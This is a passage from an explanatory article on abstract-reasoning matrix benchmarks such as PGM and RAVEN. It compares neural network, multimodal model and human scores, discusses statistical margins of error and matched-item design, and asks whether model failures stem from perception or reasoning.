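Results from the interpolation and extrapolation regimes also suggest that perception affects accuracy. Every item in both regimes has a rule on colour or size, and training uses half of the values. These are every second value for interpolation and the lowest five, which are closer together, for extrapolation. On new items with the same values as in training, WReN scored 79.0 percent in the interpolation regime and 69.3 percent in the extrapolation regime. The lower score may be because close values are harder to tell apart, or because the low values include the smallest shapes, which are hard to see.

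**Lines and shapes.** WReN scored 32 points higher on lines than on shapes, which are smaller. This again suggests a perceptual cause, although lines and shapes don't have the same mix of rules.

The published figures aren't fully consistent. Every item in the table has exactly one relation, so the overall score should fall between the lowest and highest relation scores, 53.2 and 64.7 percent, but the paper reports 68.5 percent. The relation scores may weight items differently from the overall score, for instance by counting every combination of object and attribute equally. The gap between number and size is too large for this to matter, but a ranking of relations that are a few points apart is not very reliable.

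A further analysis suggests that the relation matters most. When WReN also had to identify the parts of each rule, it solved 86.8 percent of the items whose relations it identified correctly and 32.1 percent of the others. The figures were 79.5 and 49.0 percent for attributes, and 78.2 and 62.2 percent for objects. However, a network that can't detect that the shapes are growing can't identify the progression either, so a wrongly identified relation may result from an error in perception.

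### What noise costs

WReN solved 78.3 percent of items when Barrett and colleagues removed the noise attributes and 62.6 percent when they left them in. The relations are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the 15.7-point difference.

Accidental rules can explain little of the 15-point drop with noise, since even an unchecked noise attribute would look like a progression in only about 1 percent of items. The network may have had trouble working out which attributes to ignore, which is what noise is meant to test. But noise also makes the figures harder to read. If the rule is about type, and size and shade vary at random, some hexagons will be tiny and pale. A designer could separate these effects by letting the noise attributes vary only among a few values that are easy to see. If the drop stayed at 15 points, hard-to-read figures would be an unlikely cause.

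### People and networks on RAVEN

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested both people and networks and sorted the scores by layout. The number of correct answers in the second column is inferred, as explained below.

| Layout | People | Correct out of 44 | Best network | WReN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure in the centre | 95.5% | 42 | 58.1% | 13.1% |
| 2×2 grid | 81.8% | 36 | 46.5% | 28.6% |
| 3×3 grid | 79.5% | 35 | 50.4% | 28.3% |
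| Left and right | 86.4% | 38 | 65.8% | 7.5% |
| Up and down | 81.8% | 36 | 67.1% | 6.3% |
| One inside another | 86.4% | 38 | 69.1% | 8.4% |
| Grid inside a figure | 81.8% | 36 | 60.1% | 10.6% |
| Reported average | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 14.7% |

People did best on the single centred figure, but the best network did better on all four layouts with two parts than on that figure. WReN averaged 14.7 percent, close to the 12.5 percent expected from blind guessing, but it scored well above chance on the two grids and well below chance on layouts with two parts, where it must have systematically chosen wrong options.

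RAVEN's original options let a solver pick the answer by majority vote, and the best network appears to have seen all eight options together. Its profile may therefore show which options were easiest to compare instead of which rules were easiest to find. The difference between its profile and the human one doesn't establish that people and networks find different structures difficult.

The human scores also seem to rest on only 44 answers per layout, perhaps from 22 people who each solved two items of every kind. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor the number of items each person solved, but all seven scores are multiples of 1/44. The score of 79.55 percent is 35 out of 44, and no smaller number of answers gives that percentage. The reported average of 84.41 percent matches 260 correct answers out of 308, one fewer correct answer than the total for the seven layouts.

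If there were 44 answers per layout, 36 correct answers give a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 68 to 90 percent. The interval for the centred figure is 85 to 99 percent, so people probably found this layout easier than most of the others. Both intervals would be wider if the same people answered several items, because their answers would not be independent.

The smaller differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues note that people did better on the left-right layout than on the up-down layout, with 38 correct answers against 36, and connect this to *inversion effects*, such as the difficulty of recognising upside-down faces. The networks' scores are more precise because each layout has 2,000 test items, but the best network's 1.3-point difference between these two layouts could still be chance.

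The people and the networks also had different tasks. The participants were college students from a psychology department's volunteer pool, who practised on items with only one non-constant rule. They then saw only items that Zhang and colleagues considered "easily perceptible", in case some had impaired vision. The networks had far more practice, training on 42,000 items, but their test included all items, even those that were hard to see.

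### How many items a subtype needs

The margin of error shrinks slowly as the number of items grows. For a score p on n items, the usual 95 percent margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true score of 80 percent, the margin is ±11 points with 50 items, ±5.5 points with 200 and ±2.8 points with 800.

Comparing two subtypes takes even more items, since both scores are uncertain. Suppose a model solves 130 of 200 OR items and 106 of 200 XOR items, a gap of 12 points. If the two sets of items are unrelated, the margin on the gap is about ±9.6 points. Matching the items reduces this margin. If each XOR item has an OR twin with the same shapes, sizes and layout, items that are hard for other reasons tend to be hard in both versions, so they add little noise to the comparison. If the model solves only the OR version in 40 of the 200 pairs and only the XOR version in 16, the gap is still 12 points,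 but the margin falls to about ±7.

Testing PGM's 29 triples with 200 items each would take 5,800 items. A model can work through them easily, but a person who took one minute per item would need 97 hours. Researchers therefore have to spread the items over many people, and the margin of error depends on the number of people as well as the number of items. They should also expect a few false alarms, because with 29 triples, one or two true values will typically fall outside their 95 percent intervals by chance.

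Most questions about subtypes cannot be answered with a small sample of items. Three of the 18 sample items that Barrett and colleagues published for human readers use XOR as their only rule, each on a different attribute. However many people took them, these three items could not show whether people find XOR itself difficult.

### Designing a clean comparison

Matched items have to vary the relation and the attribute separately. In PGM, progression and consistent union can each apply to the number of shapes or to their size, so a designer can make four versions of each item, one for each combination, and keep everything else fixed.

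| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both size versions are hard | The solver has trouble seeing size |
| Both union versions are hard | The solver has trouble with the relation |
| Only one version is hard | The solver has trouble with that combination |

To check whether solvers can see the size differences, the designer can show them two cells and ask which contains the larger shapes. A solver who often gets this wrong can't be expected to find a progression in size. The designer should also run the context-blind test separately for each of the four versions, because a rule can seem easy when the answer options give away the answer, as may have happened with OR. Items in which several rules fit the grid don't belong in any subtype.

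When people are compared with a model, both need the same items, options and instructions. This is usually hard to check. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people.

They then measured how much such details matter. In their main study, 100 people answered questions about 960 images online. Each person saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and the question came either before the image or only after it. Accuracy rose from 66.9 percent after a brief glimpse to 81.0 percent when people knew the question and had unlimited time, and on one test the conditions differed by 24 points. Of the 20 AI models they tested, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse and 6 beat people who had the question and unlimited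 time. None of the images were matrices, and people get far more than 80 milliseconds to solve a matrix, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over. Matrix scores probably do depend on testing conditions too.

Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and letting people look at their own pace. When small details matter, people should be able to zoom in, or researchers should report that the screen limited their scores. The published human score on one older test was 98.95 percent, but participants in the new study reached at best 60.6 percent on a sample of its items, perhaps because they couldn't make out small objects on a fixed-size screen. PGM's ten sizes could cause the same problem.

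The report should then give enough detail for readers to judge the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Reports on matrix tests should also describe participants' practice, because people who have learned the rules from a booklet, as in Preuß and Preckel's study, take a different test from people who have never seen a matrix. A fair design could include both groups and report their results separately.

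### Seeing and reasoning in recent models

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tested 21 models that accept images on 1,391 visual puzzles, including 287 matrices with four options each. About half the matrices use abstract figures and the rest pictures of real objects. The percentages in brackets are 95 percent intervals. The intervals for people are calculated here from 60 answers each, treated as independent.

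| Solver | Abstract matrices | Matrices with real objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 46.1% (38–54) | 86.3% (80–91) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort (OpenAI) | 80.1% (73–86) | 80.1% (73–86) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 60.3% (52–68) | 89.7% (84–94) |
| People | 88.3% (78–94) | 96.7% (89–99) |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 percent on the abstract matrices at medium effort, so it may be about as good as the people on these items. The scores at the two effort levels differ by seven items in a single run.

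One possible cause of the 34-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a difference in token limits. GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the script for the other commercial models limited them to 1,024. If that limit cut off Claude Opus 5's reasoning on hard items, its score understates its ability. All models also received images shrunk to at most 250,000 pixels. If nine cells and four options shared that space evenly, each would measure at most 139 by 139 pixels.

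Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote the abstract matrices by hand or adapted them from public aptitude and civil-service tests, keeping the rule but changing the shapes or counts. No program generated any of the matrices from rules. They publish no scores by rule, so the results don't show whether a model that fails has trouble with XOR or with progressions. The abstract and real-object items aren't matched pairs, so the 40-point gap between Claude Opus 5's scores on them could come from the pictures, the rules or both.

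To find out whether models fail at seeing or at reasoning, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took 209 of the real-object puzzles, 98 of them matrices, and asked five models to describe each picture before solving it. GPT-5.2 compared the descriptions with references that people had checked. The paper gives the share of correct answers among puzzles with correct descriptions. Its counts also make it possible to work out the share among the others:

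| Model | Correct answers after a correct description | Correct answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

The three older models scored at or below the chance rate of 25 percent when their descriptions were faulty, as one would expect if they had misread the picture. The two newest models scored the same whether their descriptions were correct or faulty. Some descriptions judged faulty may have been good enough, since GPT-5.2 and the human checkers disagreed on 6 to 8 percent of all the descriptions these two models wrote. A model can also use details it never mentions. So a faulty description is little evidence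 that these two models misread the picture.

Claude Opus 5 made 16 of its 19 errors after a correct description, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 21 of its 25, which suggests that reasoning was the main problem. But the checker accepted descriptions with small omissions, which may be enough to make a model miss a rule.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, reached the opposite conclusion for ARC-style puzzles and similar tests. They had a model describe each image separately, so that it couldn't find the rule at that stage, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. Models did much better this way. In the original setting, about 80 percent of the failures began with a perception error.

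That share probably overestimates how many failures better perception would fix. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes before reasoning, so a case where a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule counts as a perception failure. Their better evidence is that a weak model given a strong model's descriptions did almost as well as the strong model working from the pictures. That test included no matrices, though, so the balance between perception and reasoning failures could be different on matrix problems.

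Generated matrices allow a simpler test, because the program has an exact description of every cell. A researcher can give a model the picture and, separately, the list of values behind it, such as "3 hexagons, size 4, shade 7". If the model solves the list but not the picture, its difficulty is in reading the picture. The test can only compare a model with itself, since people find lists harder than pictures.

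Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, come close to this design but use different items for the two formats. They gave models 140 of RAVEN's picture items and 200 newly generated text matrices, and the models did better on the text. Nine people solved only 43 percent of the text items. For pictures, the paper uses RAVEN's human average, which it gives as 81.4 percent instead of 84.4. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the models, not the task, explain the difficulty with pictures. They may be right, but the two formats also differ in their rules and answer options, and the human score for pictures comes from items selected to be easy to see.

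Their results on the text items also show that the answer format matters. When models had to write the missing cell instead of choosing it, GPT-5 rose from 54.0 to 60.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0 to 38.5 percent, which reversed their ranking. A comparison of subtypes that uses options for some and free answers for others would not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the rule.

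### The dispute over human scores

Barrett and colleagues decided against a human baseline for PGM, calling it "misleading" because people come to such a test without preparation, while the network has trained on 1.2 million items whose content the researchers control. They tried some items informally and found that experienced people could score above 80 percent, but people new to such tests "would often fail to answer all the questions".

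That phrase could mean that beginners got some items wrong or that they got all of them wrong. Yang and colleagues take it to mean that beginners failed almost all the items, and conclude that PGM separates beginners from experienced people too sharply to measure a wide range of ability. The evidence is too weak to support this, since the paper gives neither the number of participants nor the beginners' scores.

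Zhang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in training. They saw the lack of a human score in earlier work as a gap, and pointed out that people scored higher than the networks even though only the networks had trained intensively. This argument is sound as long as people score higher. Once a network trained on RAVEN overtakes them, we can't tell whether it reasons better or has just practised more. The argument also assumes that the items were equally readable for people and networks, but they were not.

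The objection is different for models that take the test without special training, such as those in VRIQ. They may have seen many matrices in training or only a few, so comparing them with unprepared people might be fair or very unfair. Testing practised people would at least show how much practice helps.

Epifania and colleagues raise a different concern, that datasets such as PGM lack *psychometric validation*, meaning evidence from people's answers that the items reliably measure the intended ability. This limits their use for assessing people. It also weakens a human baseline, because an average of 84 percent on unvalidated items may reflect the drawing, the options or the instructions. The concern is less serious for comparing subtypes. A researcher can find out whether people and a model both struggle with XOR by using matched items with one clear answer, without needing a score that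 measures general intelligence. The researcher could then use the LLTM to estimate the difficulty of each rule separately for people and for the model.

Yang and colleagues describe a proposal by other researchers to collect generators instead of items and give the same generated items to people and machines. The Sandia matrices come closest to allowing this, because their creators have published people's answers. A researcher could give a model the same 840 items and compare its results with people's, rule by rule. But the items have been public for years, so a recent model may have seen them in training.
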